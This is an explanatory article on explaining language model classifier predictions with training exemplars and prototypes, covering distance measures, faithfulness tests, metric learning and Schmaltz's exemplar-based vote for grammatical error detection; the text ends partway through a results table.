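# Explaining Language Model Predictions by Training Exemplars and Prototypes

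## Explaining a prediction by showing similar training examples

A language model is a neural network trained on text. It is often used for classification, where it takes a passage and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Explanation by example is a family of methods that explain a single prediction by showing a person either a few labelled training examples that lie close to the new passage in the model's internal activations, or a small set of learned vectors that stand for groups of such examples. The person can then check what sort of text the model handles in the same way, and whether the labels of those texts support the prediction.

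Su, Li and Lease point out in *Wrapper Boxes* that linking a prediction to particular training examples can expose labelling errors and gaps in the data. The link also gives people something concrete to dispute when a decision goes against them. This approach doesn't help where the training data must stay private.

### From text to class scores

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 methods for explaining natural language processing (NLP) models and uses the review "This movie is great. I love it." as its running example. Suppose a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google, is given this review. Software first splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through twelve processing blocks. Each block recomputes every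 token's vector as a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors, so by the end the vector for "great" also carries information about "movie" and "love". BERT also adds a special token to the text for classification tasks, and the classifier uses that token's final vector. A vector that the model computes for an input or for one of its tokens is called a representation.

A final linear layer turns the representation r into one score per class:

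z = Wr + b

W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one by dividing each class's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes.

This example uses a representation with three entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Let the review have r = (2, 1, −1), let the weights be (1, 0.5, 0) for "positive" and (−0.5, 0, 1) for "negative", and let b be zero. The positive score is then 2.5 and the negative score is −2, so softmax gives "positive" a probability of about 0.99.

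The linear layer also gives a reason to look at neighbours. If two inputs have representations r and r′, their scores differ by W(r − r′), so inputs with close enough representations get nearly the same scores. However, two reviews can get identical scores even when their representations are far apart, because W maps some differences between representations to zero.

### Exemplars, prototypes and the support set

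To explain predictions by example, a researcher runs a collection of labelled texts through the trained model and stores each text's representation, its label and the model's own prediction for it. This store is the support set. When a new review arrives, a program computes the distance from its representation to every stored one and retrieves the closest. With the invented numbers above, and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, a support set of three reviews might look like this:

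| Stored review | Label | Representation | Distance to the new review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is awesome | positive | (1.8, 1.1, −0.9) | 0.24 |
| The TV show is great | positive | (2.3, 0.6, −1) | 0.50 |
| I wanted to love this movie | negative | (−0.4, 1, 0.8) | 3.00 |

Each retrieved review is an exemplar, which is a single training example, or one token of it, used to explain a prediction. A K-nearest-neighbour (K-NN) classifier also makes its prediction from such examples, using the labels of the K stored examples closest to the input. With K = 3 and equal votes, the classifier predicts "positive" from the reviews in the table by two votes to one. If closer neighbours get more weight, the negative review has little effect on the prediction.

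A prototype is a learned or averaged vector that stands for a group of training examples. The average of the two positive reviews in the table is (2.05, 0.85, −0.95), but no actual review has this representation. To see what it stands for, a person has to look up real examples near it.

Papers differ on whether "exemplar" and "prototype" mean the same thing. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, treat them as synonyms. Schmaltz, in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2021), chooses "exemplar" because his method uses the stored vectors directly, in contrast to prototypical networks, an earlier design that compares an input with the mean of each class. His method matches against every token in the support set, which he considers a strength for explanation. Exemplars are easier to audit than class means because an auditor who doubts one can open the single document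 it came from and correct the label.

A K-NN classifier over stored representations is a separate model from the network that produced them. It is a surrogate if it is trained to reproduce the network's predictions, but not all such classifiers are. Su and colleagues, for example, fit K-NN, decision trees and clustering to a network's representations, and state that the result is not meant to approximate the network. Its examples explain the new classifier's predictions, which can differ from the network's.

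### Three meanings of "why this prediction?"

Someone who asks why the model labelled the review "positive" may want to know which training examples the model treats as similar. Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns a list of texts, such as "The movie is awesome", whose representations in the finished model are closest to the review's.

Someone may instead want to know a training example's influence, meaning how much a prediction would change if the example were removed or given less weight. Influence estimates approximate this change. A short distance between the input and an exemplar does not show that the exemplar influenced the prediction. Schmaltz allows the support set to overlap only partly with the training set, or not at all, so a review added to the support set after training can be the nearest exemplar even though it had no effect on the model's parameters. An influential training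 example may also be far from the input, because every training example can change weights that all inputs share.

A different reader may care about which parts of the input mattered. Here the answer is a set of word-importance scores. The simplest recipe is leave-one-out, which Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, define as

importance of a word = confidence on the full text − confidence with that word removed

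If deleting "great" lowers the model's confidence in "positive" from 0.99 to 0.90, the word gets a score of 0.09. This score gives no information about the training data. Exemplars come from the training data, but they don't show which features made them similar to the input. "The TV show is great" may be close because it contains the word "great", because it is a short sentence of praise, or for some reason that no reader would guess.

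### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces its reader. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't convince anyone. If people labeled the review themselves and listed their reasons, that list would be perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

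Exemplars are especially easy to overrate as explanations of how a model made its prediction. An ordinary text search could find "The movie is awesome" as a sensible match for "This movie is great" without using the classifier. The distance between examples therefore has to come from the model's own representations. Lyu and colleagues observe that if it came from the words alone, the explanation would be the same whichever model made the prediction. Even a distance based on the model's representations is only a partial explanation, because it shows which examples ended up close together but not how the model placed them there.

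People's approval of an explanation does not show that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model works. Anyone who could tell this by inspection would not need the explanation. When a retrieved training example looks odd, the retrieval method may be misrepresenting the model, or the model may really group texts in an odd way, which is what an auditor would hope to discover. Lyu and colleagues criticize studies of similarity-based explanation for mostly measuring plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to people. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so a claim that a method is faithful means little without the test behind it.

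### Why look to the data instead of the parameters

Schmaltz thinks that trying to trace a prediction back to particular parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, is generally hopeless, even for someone with access to them. This is partly because there are so many (the version of BERT he used has 340 million) and partly because they are non-identifiable, meaning that the model's outputs don't determine its parameter values, since many different settings compute exactly the same function.

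Suppose that a plain linear step produces the representation in the three-number example. If we multiply the weights that produce its third entry by ten, the review's representation becomes (2, 1, −10). If we also divide the final layer's weights for that entry by ten, the negative score is still −2, and no score changes for any other input. A final-layer weight of 1 is now 0.1, but the model behaves the same, so the size of that weight alone cannot measure its importance. Swapping two internal units along with all their connections gives another equivalent setting, and a large network has an enormous number of such swaps.

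A related problem affects attention weights, the mixing proportions that a model computes for each input, which many researchers had read as explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Jain and Wallace (2019) on a negative film review, in which the original weights favoured "waste" and "asking". Jain and Wallace moved the weight onto "myself" and "was", and the prediction stayed practically the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these patterns were artificial and that models seldom reached them in training, even under pressure to do so. But Pruthi and colleagues later trained models to give minimal attention to gendered words while still relying on them.

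An advantage of training examples is that people can read them, and changing the model's weights does not alter a stored review's text or label. But it can change how the reviews rank by distance. The tenfold rescaling above leaves every prediction the same, but it increases the distance from the new review to "The movie is awesome" from 0.24 to about 1.02, while the distance to "The TV show is great" stays at 0.50. As a result, the nearest exemplar changes.

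Lyu and colleagues make the general argument that models with equal outputs may still work differently inside and so deserve different explanations, just as different sorting algorithms return the same list by different procedures. This argument is hard to apply when models differ only by a change of scale. Using training examples makes the explanation readable, but the choice of distance brings back part of the non-identifiability.

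### Earlier work

The idea is older than neural language models. In artificial intelligence, case-based reasoning solves a new problem by finding similar past ones. Martin (1995), in *Instance-Based Learning*, described case-based reasoning and nearest-neighbour methods as the two types of learning from stored instances, and noted that nearest neighbour fell out of favour in the 1980s but later gained new users because it was simple. Psychologists had meanwhile proposed exemplar theories of human concepts, in which people judge a new thing by its resemblance to remembered instances. In 1999, Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's output by showing the training cases with the most similar hidden activations. Schmaltz likens his method to the exemplar systems of around 1990, but says it depends less on hand-designed features because a deep network learns the representation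 in which it compares examples.

Papernot and McDaniel extended the comparison to every layer of a deep network. Their deep K-nearest neighbours method stores each layer's output for all training examples. For a new input, it finds the 75 closest training examples at each layer, then counts how many of these neighbours have a label different from each candidate label. It predicts the candidate with the lowest count and gives the neighbours as the explanation. The experiments used images. The original network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, and the neighbour-based version 99.1%. The figures were 90.6% and 90.9% on house numbers, and 93.4% and 93.6% on traffic signs.

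Wallace and colleagues applied the method to text. They replaced the softmax layer of two kinds of network with a neighbour vote, which changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on five classification tasks. On film-review sentiment, one network went from 86.7% to 86.6%. The representations evidently keep most of the information that the final layer uses. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence that the two classifiers agree on individual reviews, because classifiers with those two scores could disagree on more than a quarter of the test set if their errors fell on different reviews. The explanations were also unwieldy, since each prediction drew on 300 training examples, 75 at each of four layers. Schmaltz's 2021 method uses eight exemplars and trains their weighted vote to reproduce the original classifier's predictions.

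## Choosing the representation and the distance

Two people can retrieve exemplars from the same classifier for the same review and get different texts if they store different vectors for each text or measure the distance between vectors differently. The classifier's predictions alone do not determine either choice.

### Which layer

Researchers can choose from twelve sets of vectors in BERT, one from each block. They usually use the last hidden layer, which feeds the final linear layer, so texts with close vectors there get nearly the same scores. Closeness in an earlier layer doesn't guarantee similar scores, because later blocks can enlarge a small difference or remove a large one.

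The drawback of the last layer is that training on labels does not reward distinctions that aren't needed to predict those labels. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, took news items from four categories, merged the categories at random into two classes, and trained a small network on the merged labels. They then checked whether the nearest training item came from the same original category as the test item. It did 53% of the time with Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer, and 58% with the vectors of all layers joined together. A random pick within the right merged class would succeed about half the time, so these neighbours supported the label but showed almost nothing about the original category. On photographs, with a larger network and five categories in each merged class, the figures were 29% and 49%.

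Papernot and McDaniel's method avoids choosing a layer by using all of them, but a person then has a separate list of neighbours to read for each layer.

### One vector per text or per token

One vector per text is enough to explain the label of a whole review. Schmaltz stores one vector per token, taken from a convolutional layer on top of BERT, so his exemplar can be a single word in its context. This takes more storage, because 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each need two million vectors instead of 10,000.

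A researcher who wants one vector per text has to get it from the token vectors. BERT has a special classification token for this purpose. Most generative language models are autoregressive, meaning they compute each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. In these models only the last token's vector can carry information from the whole text, so Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) chose it in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*. They also tried joining all the token vectors of a sentence end to end, but gave this up because the distances then mostly reflected which words the sentences contained.

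The mean over all positions also covers the whole text, but it dilutes local differences. If only one token's vector changes in a 100-token review, the mean moves by a hundredth of that change. In practice, a word such as "not" changes the vectors of other tokens too, so the dilution is usually milder.

The safest rule is to store the vector that the classifier uses. If the final layer takes the last token's vector, neighbours found using the mean of the token vectors are based on a quantity that the prediction did not directly use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly requires that similarity scores reflect the model's actual representation, which is true by construction when the encoder used for retrieval also feeds the prediction.

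### Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product

Three measures are common. For vectors a and b they are

Euclidean distance: ‖a − b‖ = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

dot product: a·b = Σ aᵢbᵢ

cosine: a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. A small distance means that two vectors are similar, and so does a large dot product or cosine. Take the test vector (1, 1) and two stored vectors:

| Stored vector | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
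|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.71 | 4.12 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the test vector is (1, 1) and the stored vectors are (5, 0) and (1, 1). The dot product ranks (5, 0) first, while cosine and Euclidean distance both rank the identical vector, (1, 1), first.

The identity ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b links the three measures. If all the stored vectors have the same length, the measures produce the same ranking, so any disagreement comes from differences in length. According to Hanawa and colleagues, a long vector is certain to outrank a better match under the dot product if the better match is shorter than the long vector's length times its cosine with the test vector. Here the better match has length 1.41, which is less than 5 × 0.71, so the long vector ranks higher.

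Length can still carry information. Doubling the representation (2, 1, −1) from the earlier example doubles its scores from 2.5 and −2 to 5 and −4, which raises the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to more than 0.999. Cosine treats these two vectors as identical, so it can pair a borderline review with one the model classifies very confidently.

### Weighting the axes

Euclidean distance gives every axis the same weight. For a test point at the origin, the stored point (0, 2) is at distance 2 and (3, 0) is at distance 3, so (0, 2) is nearer. If the first axis gets a weight of 0.25 in the squared distance, the distance to (3, 0) becomes √(0.25 × 9) = 1.5 and the distance to (0, 2) is still 2, so (3, 0) is now nearer.

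The Mahalanobis distance generalises this weighting:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y))

M is a square matrix whose diagonal entries weight single axes and whose other entries weight pairs of axes. M must be positive semidefinite, which means the expression under the root is never negative. Any such M can be written as LᵀL, and the distance then equals ‖Lx − Ly‖, the ordinary Euclidean distance after applying the linear map L to both points. In the example, L halves the first coordinate.

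The classic version sets M to the inverse of the stored vectors' covariance matrix, so directions in which the vectors vary a lot count for less. This solves the rescaling problem from the previous section. Multiplying the third entry of every representation by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred, so the distances stay the same. However, a trained classifier's representations often vary most along the direction that separates the classes, and this version shrinks differences along that direction.

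### Learning the distance

Metric learning chooses M or L from data. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) lists the kinds of data it can use: numerical similarity ratings, pairs marked as similar or dissimilar, and triplets in which the first example is more like the second than the third. Class labels can supply the pairs and triplets.

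Neighbourhood components analysis, which Goldberger and colleagues proposed in 2004, makes a soft version of nearest-neighbour classification as accurate as possible. It gives training example i a random neighbour j with probability

pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Lxᵢ − Lxⱼ‖²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖Lxᵢ − Lxₖ‖²)

and then chooses L to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, where j runs over the other examples with the same label as i.

This sum is the expected number of training examples that would get the right label from their random neighbour. Suppose the origin and (3, 0) are positive reviews and (0, 2) is a negative one. With equal weights, the origin's probability of drawing the positive neighbour is e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.007. With the first axis weighted by 0.25, it is e⁻²·²⁵ / (e⁻²·²⁵ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.85. The objective therefore favours the second weighting, at least for this example.

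A triplet loss works with an anchor a, an example p that should be close to it, and an example n that should be farther away:

loss = max(0, ‖La − Lp‖² − ‖La − Ln‖² + m)

The margin m is how much farther away n should be. With m = 1 and the same three points, the loss is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6 under equal weights. It drops to zero after the reweighting, because 2.25 − 4 + 1 is negative. A triplet that already satisfies the margin has no further effect on training. A neural network can replace the linear map L in both objectives.

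A learned distance can retrieve better examples and still describe the classifier less accurately. A distance learned from human labels captures how to separate those labels, which may differ from how the classifier separates its inputs. Fitting the distance to the classifier's own predictions would be better suited to explaining the classifier. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate encoder, AirRep, so that similarity in its space estimates training influence for a given task and model. Neighbours in that space therefore reflect estimated influence rather than which texts the original model represents similarly.

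### The metric inside a classifier

In one sense, a network trained only to classify has already learned a metric. Its layers up to the last hidden one form a function f from texts to vectors, so ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ is a distance between texts. Training shapes f, and although the training loss has no term that compares pairs of texts, it still tends to group texts by label.

The standard loss for a classifier is −log of the probability that it gives to the correct class. For two classes, the change in the representation r that reduces this loss fastest is

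(1 − probability of the correct class) × (weights of the correct class − weights of the other class)

With the weights from the earlier example, (1, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 1), training therefore pushes positive reviews along (1.5, 0.5, −1) and negative reviews the opposite way. This groups texts by label, but it determines only part of their geometry, because the loss does not push them in directions that don't affect the scores.

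Hanawa and colleagues measured how often the nearest training item had the class that the network predicted for the test item. In a news dataset with four categories, the classes matched 39% of the time when they compared raw inputs by Euclidean distance, and 84% of the time when they compared last-layer representations. On photographs, the figure rose from 26% to essentially 100% with the larger network. Consistent with this, Wallace and colleagues found that a neighbour vote nearly matched the softmax layer's accuracy.

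Measuring distance in the class scores, ‖W(r − r′)‖, removes the freedom to rescale the representation but discards too much of its content. This is a Mahalanobis distance with M = WᵀW, and it stays the same when the representation is rescaled and W is adjusted to compensate. In the earlier three-review example, it puts "The TV show is great" at 0.18 from the new review and "The movie is awesome" at 0.25, which reverses the Euclidean order. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a distance based only on that difference would treat all reviews with a 0.99 probability of "positive" as the same review. Exemplars are useful because the representation contains more than the scores, and the choice of distance for that extra content remains partly a matter of convention.

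### Sanity tests for similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for a measure that selects training examples as explanations. In the model randomisation test, they ranked the training examples by similarity to a test input, once with the trained network and once with a copy that had random weights. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure ignores what the model learned. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class that the model predicted. In the identical subclass test, which merges the original categories into broader classes, the top-ranked example must also come from the same original category as the test input.

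They compared 14 measures on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 500 test inputs in each of ten repetitions. Nine measures applied Euclidean distance, cosine or dot product to the raw input, the last hidden layer or all hidden layers. The other five used gradients, which list how an example's loss would respond to a small change in each model parameter. Two examples count as similar if training on them would change the parameters in similar directions. The influence function is a dot product of gradients with a correction for the curvature of the training loss, and the Fisher kernel uses a different correction matrix. Relative influence is the cosine version of the influence function.

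| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class (%) | Same subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, raw input | failed | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Euclidean, last layer | passed | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Euclidean, all layers | failed | 84.8 | 69.1 |
| Cosine, raw input | failed | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all layers | failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Dot product, raw input | failed | 33.6 | 34.6 |
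| Dot product, last layer | failed | 57.9 | 28.4 |
| Dot product, all layers | failed | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Influence function | passed | 37.2 | 30.9 |
| Relative influence | passed | 77.9 | 65.9 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 22.6 | 18.0 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 70.1 | 40.3 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine, the only measure they found to do well on all three tests. The all-layer measures failed the randomisation test because their two rankings correlated at more than 0.7 on some datasets. The test was not strict, since last-layer Euclidean distance and cosine passed with correlations of about 0.6 on one tabular dataset. On the two text datasets, their correlations stayed below 0.2.

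Long vectors account for most of the poor results. In one image experiment, the influence function chose the same truck as the best match for an airplane, a frog and a bird. The truck's cosine with each was about 0.0001, but its vector was extremely long. The influence function also returned the same sports story about a Greek judoka for two unrelated headlines, one about a poll in the 2004 US presidential race and one about hiring at IBM. Relative influence does much better than the plain influence function because it uses cosine instead of dot product, which removes the effect of length.

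The near-perfect class score of gradient cosine needs more caution. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals

cos(e, e′) × cos(r, r′)

where e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one for the label and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, the first factor is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. The measure therefore takes the labels as an input, and the identical class test then checks whether the labels match. The first factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient does add information. For an auditor, though, the use of labels can be a disadvantage. If a near-copy of the new review carries the wrong label in the training data, last-layer distance will bring it to the top, whereas gradient cosine will push it down.

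The two class tests assess plausibility, and a similarity measure can do well on them for reasons unrelated to the model. For the poll headline, cosine similarity on the raw input, which does not use the network, found another poll story with the right label, while cosine similarity on the last layer returned a hurricane report from the wrong category.

### Later tests on language models

These results came before large language models were common, and the text networks had fewer than 32,000 parameters. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the same-class test on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which have about seven billion parameters each, after fine-tuning them on small datasets. On a task with five emotion categories, the training example with the most similar representation had the right category 88.5% of the time for Llama2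 and 92.2% for Mistral, compared with 33.2% and 43.8% for the best influence method. On a sentence-transformation task with ten categories, representation similarity scored 100% for both models, while the influence methods scored between 14% and 54.1%. On simple arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 94%.

The advantage was smaller further down the ranking. When Li and colleagues took as many top-ranked examples as a category contained, only 48% of those for Llama2 on the emotion task belonged to the right category. They also did not test gradient cosine, which had performed best in the earlier comparison. Their simplest gradient method used a dot product instead. Their results therefore support representations over unnormalised gradients, but do not show whether representations also outperform normalised gradients.

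In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods, including normalised gradients, to see whether they rank the same training documents highly. They used seven language models with up to eight billion parameters and five text-generation datasets. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. Gradient rankings had almost no correlation with embedding rankings. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Across types, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings from separate models. They scored nearly all methods with dot products, so vector length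 may account for some of the disagreement.

No measure has been established as the right one for language models. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, computed on the vector the classifier uses to make its prediction, have the best support for showing which texts it represents alike. A careful user would check whether both measures select the same exemplars.

### What makes two representations close

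A list of neighbours does not show why they are close. When Schoenegger and Roth read the neighbours by hand, they found refusals of unsafe requests next to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated.

Metric Learning Encoding Models (MLEMs) address this question by predicting the distances between representations from known properties of the texts. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, introduced the method. They generated sentences with known properties, such as tense or whether the sentence is a question, and ran them through BERT. For each pair of sentences they recorded the distance between the two representations, along with a vector D that has a 1 for every property on which the sentences differ and a 0 for the rest. They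 then fitted a Mahalanobis distance over the properties:

predicted distance = √(Dᵀ W D)

Here W holds the weights of the properties and is unrelated to the classifier's final layer. Suppose a layer gives question form a weight of 9 and tense a weight of 1. "He smiles" is then at distance 1 from "He smiled" and distance 3 from "Who smiles?", so its nearest neighbours will share its form before they share its tense. The researchers measure how much a property matters by shuffling its values across pairs and checking how much worse the predictions become.

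In BERT, question form mattered most at every layer. The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the difference between "He smiles" and "I smile" became significant only from layer 7. The main properties ranked in the same order of importance in 25 further copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. In an untrained copy, the importances hardly changed from layer to layer. An ordinary classifier could predict each of the four main properties almost perfectly from any layer, so a property can be present in a representation without having much effect on which sentences are neighbours.

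Jalouzot and colleagues later applied the method to 43 language models with between 100 million and 14 billion parameters, fitting W to make the predicted distances rank sentence pairs in the same order as the true distances. The rank correlation between the two was 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers, but only about 0.2 in the first and last ones. The twelve grammatical and word-level properties therefore explain little about neighbours in the last layers, which exemplar methods usually use. These were general models without a classification task, so distances in a sentiment classifier's last layer might follow other properties closely. To find out, an auditor could tag the support set with properties such as length, topic and the presence of the word "great", and fit the same kind of model.

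An MLEM describes average behaviour over many pairs and covers only the properties that someone thought to include. It shows correlation but does not identify the mechanism that produces the distances. To explain a single pair of texts, Ramamurthy and colleagues fit a local Mahalanobis distance. They make many altered copies of the two sentences, get the distance for each altered pair, and fit weights over the presence or absence of words. A sentence encoder placed "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" at distance 0.38, and "harp" and "keyboard" each added to the distance. A negative term for swapping one for the other partly cancelled this, presumably because both are instruments. Words that the sentences share contribute exactly zero, so the method directly explains what separates two texts but only indirectly what makes them similar.

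## Rewriting a trained classifier as a weighted vote of labelled examples

Nearest-neighbour retrieval shows similar texts beside a prediction that the classifier computed without them. Schmaltz instead uses the neighbours to compute the prediction, replacing the classifier's output with a short formula. Its inputs are the distances to eight stored tokens, the labels of the texts those tokens came from, and the scores the classifier gave the tokens. A person can recompute any of the formula's predictions by hand.

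### Splitting a document's score among its tokens

The classifier is built on a frozen BERT, whose weights don't change during training. For each token, Schmaltz joins the vectors from BERT's last four layers to a word embedding, a vector that depends only on the word, not its context. This gives 4,396 numbers per token.

The next layer is a convolution of width one. It has 1,000 filters, and each filter applies to one token at a time, multiplying the token's vector by a list of learned weights and adding a constant. The result, hₘₙ, is the output of filter m at token n. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest output of each filter in the whole document, or zero if every output is negative:

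gₘ = max(0, largest hₘₙ over all tokens n)

A linear layer turns these 1,000 values into one score per class. The added parts have about 6.6 million parameters, roughly 2% as many as BERT, and training them takes only one label per document.

Each value that survives max-pooling comes from a single token, so Schmaltz can credit it to that token. Let uₘ be the linear layer's weight on filter m for the positive class minus its weight for the negative class, and let b be the same difference between the two constants. The score of token n is

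sₙ = b + Σ uₘgₘ, where m runs over the filters whose largest output is at token n

A token counts as positive if its score is above zero. Take a three-word text, three filters with invented outputs, and b = 0:

| Filter | "a" | "great" | "film" | uₘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 |

Filters 1 and 3 have their largest outputs at "great", so "great" scores 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.6. "Film" scores −0.5 from filter 2, and "a" scores zero. The three scores add up to 2.1, which equals the document's positive score minus its negative score.

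This allows a classifier trained on whole documents to label single words, a task known as zero-shot sequence labelling. Schmaltz also fine-tunes some models with a min-max loss, which pushes the lowest token score in every document below zero. It pushes the highest score above zero in positive documents and below zero in negative ones. The loss suits tasks such as finding grammatical errors, because most words in a sentence with an error are correct. Where labels for single words exist, he can train the token scores on them directly.

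### The exemplar vector

A token's vector lists all 1,000 filter outputs at that token, before max-pooling. In the example, the vector for "great" is (2.0, 0.4, 1.5). It includes the 0.4 even though filter 2 has its largest output at another token.

For each token in the support set, Schmaltz stores its vector, its score, its document and the document's label (+1 or −1), along with the token's own label if it has one.

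A token's score depends on the other tokens in the review as well as on its own vector. Suppose a longer review contains the same "great" along with "superb", and filter 1 outputs 2.5 at "superb". "Great" then loses its credit for filter 1, and its score drops from 2.6 to 0.6 even if its vector stays the same. BERT's vectors carry some information about the surrounding words, which may reduce the problem, but a formula based on distances between vectors can only approximate the network's token scores. The distance also gives every filter the same importance, even one whose weight uₘ is close to zero.

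### The formula

For a new token n, a program finds the K stored tokens with the closest vectors and computes

fₙ = β + Σₖ wₖ (tanh(sₖ) + γYₖ)

wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

The predicted label is the sign of fₙ, which should match the sign of the network's own score sₙ. The symbols are:

- dₖ, the Euclidean distance from the new token's vector to that of the kth closest exemplar
- wₖ, the weight of that exemplar. The K weights are positive and sum to one.
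- sₖ, the score that the network gave the exemplar in its own document. The function tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, so one extreme score can't swamp the others.
- Yₖ, the label of the exemplar's document, or of the exemplar itself where word labels exist
- γ, the importance of a label relative to a squeezed score
- β, a constant that shifts every prediction towards one class
- τ, which controls how fast the weights fall with distance

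Suppose K = 3, with τ = 1, γ = 0.5 and β = 0:

| Exemplar | dₖ | wₖ | sₖ | tanh(sₖ) | Yₖ | tanh(sₖ) + γYₖ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.964 | +1 | 1.464 | 0.974 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.762 | +1 | 1.262 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.090 | −0.5 | −0.462 | −1 | −0.962 | −0.087 |

The contributions add up to about 1.20, so the prediction is positive. If an auditor finds that the nearest exemplar is mislabelled and changes the label to −1, the total drops to about 0.53, but the prediction stays positive.

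Even if the auditor reverses all three labels, the total is 0.38. The labels don't settle the vote alone because it also includes the stored scores, which are the network's own outputs. Part of the support for a prediction is therefore that the same network made similar predictions about similar tokens, which is weaker evidence than agreement among human labels. The balance between labels and scores depends on γ. A squeezed score is smaller than 1 in size, so if γ is above 1, the label determines which way each exemplar counts. With a smaller γ, a confident score can outweigh a contrary label. An auditor would want to know γ before taking the labels as the reason for a prediction.

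The weights depend only on differences between distances. Exemplars at distances 101, 102 and 103 would get the same weights as those in the table and produce the same total, even though none is close to the new token. Schmaltz therefore treats the raw distance to the nearest exemplar as a separate sign of a prediction's reliability.

### Setting K, β, γ and τ

The network's parameters stay fixed while Schmaltz fits the formula. He uses the training documents, or part of them, as the support set and splits the development set (labelled data kept out of training) in half. On one half he learns β, γ and τ by gradient descent, minimising

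−σ(sₙ) log σ(fₙ) − (1 − σ(sₙ)) log(1 − σ(fₙ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

averaged over tokens. The loss is smallest when the formula gives the same probability as the network. The target is the network's output and not the correct answer, so human labels come in only through Yₖ. Fitting on new documents also avoids a trap, since every training token would find itself in the support set at distance zero.

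Schmaltz uses the other half of the development set to choose when to stop, counting the tokens on which the formula and the network have different signs and keeping the parameters from the training pass with the lowest count. If the latest pass is not the best so far, the next pass uses only the tokens on which the formula and the network disagree.

He chose K by the same count, trying 1, 3, 5, 8 and 25 with one of his error-detection networks. For some networks 25 exemplars were slightly better than eight, but he kept eight because a person has to read them.

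### Finding grammatical errors

The main experiment uses sentences from the First Certificate in English, an exam for English learners, with 28,700 for training, 2,200 for development and 2,700 for testing. Annotators marked which words were wrong, but most of the networks received only a label for whether each sentence contained an error.

Precision is the share of flagged words that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong words that the system flags. F₁ combines the two with equal importance. F₀.₅ gives more importance to precision, on the assumption that people who use such a tool dislike false alarms:

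F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Both measures appear here on a scale from 0 to 100. Schmaltz compared his network with guessing and with earlier systems built on long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, an older design that processes text word by word.

| System | Training labels | F₁ on words |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | none | 23.4 |
| Flag every word | none | 26.4 |
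| LSTM, gradient-based scores | sentences | 20.8 |
| LSTM with attention | sentences | 28.3 |
| Filters of width 3 to 5, no BERT | sentences | 29.1 |
| Filters of width 3 to 5, BERT | sentences | 37.4 |
| Filters of width 1, BERT | sentences | 41.5 |
| LSTM | words | 34.8 |

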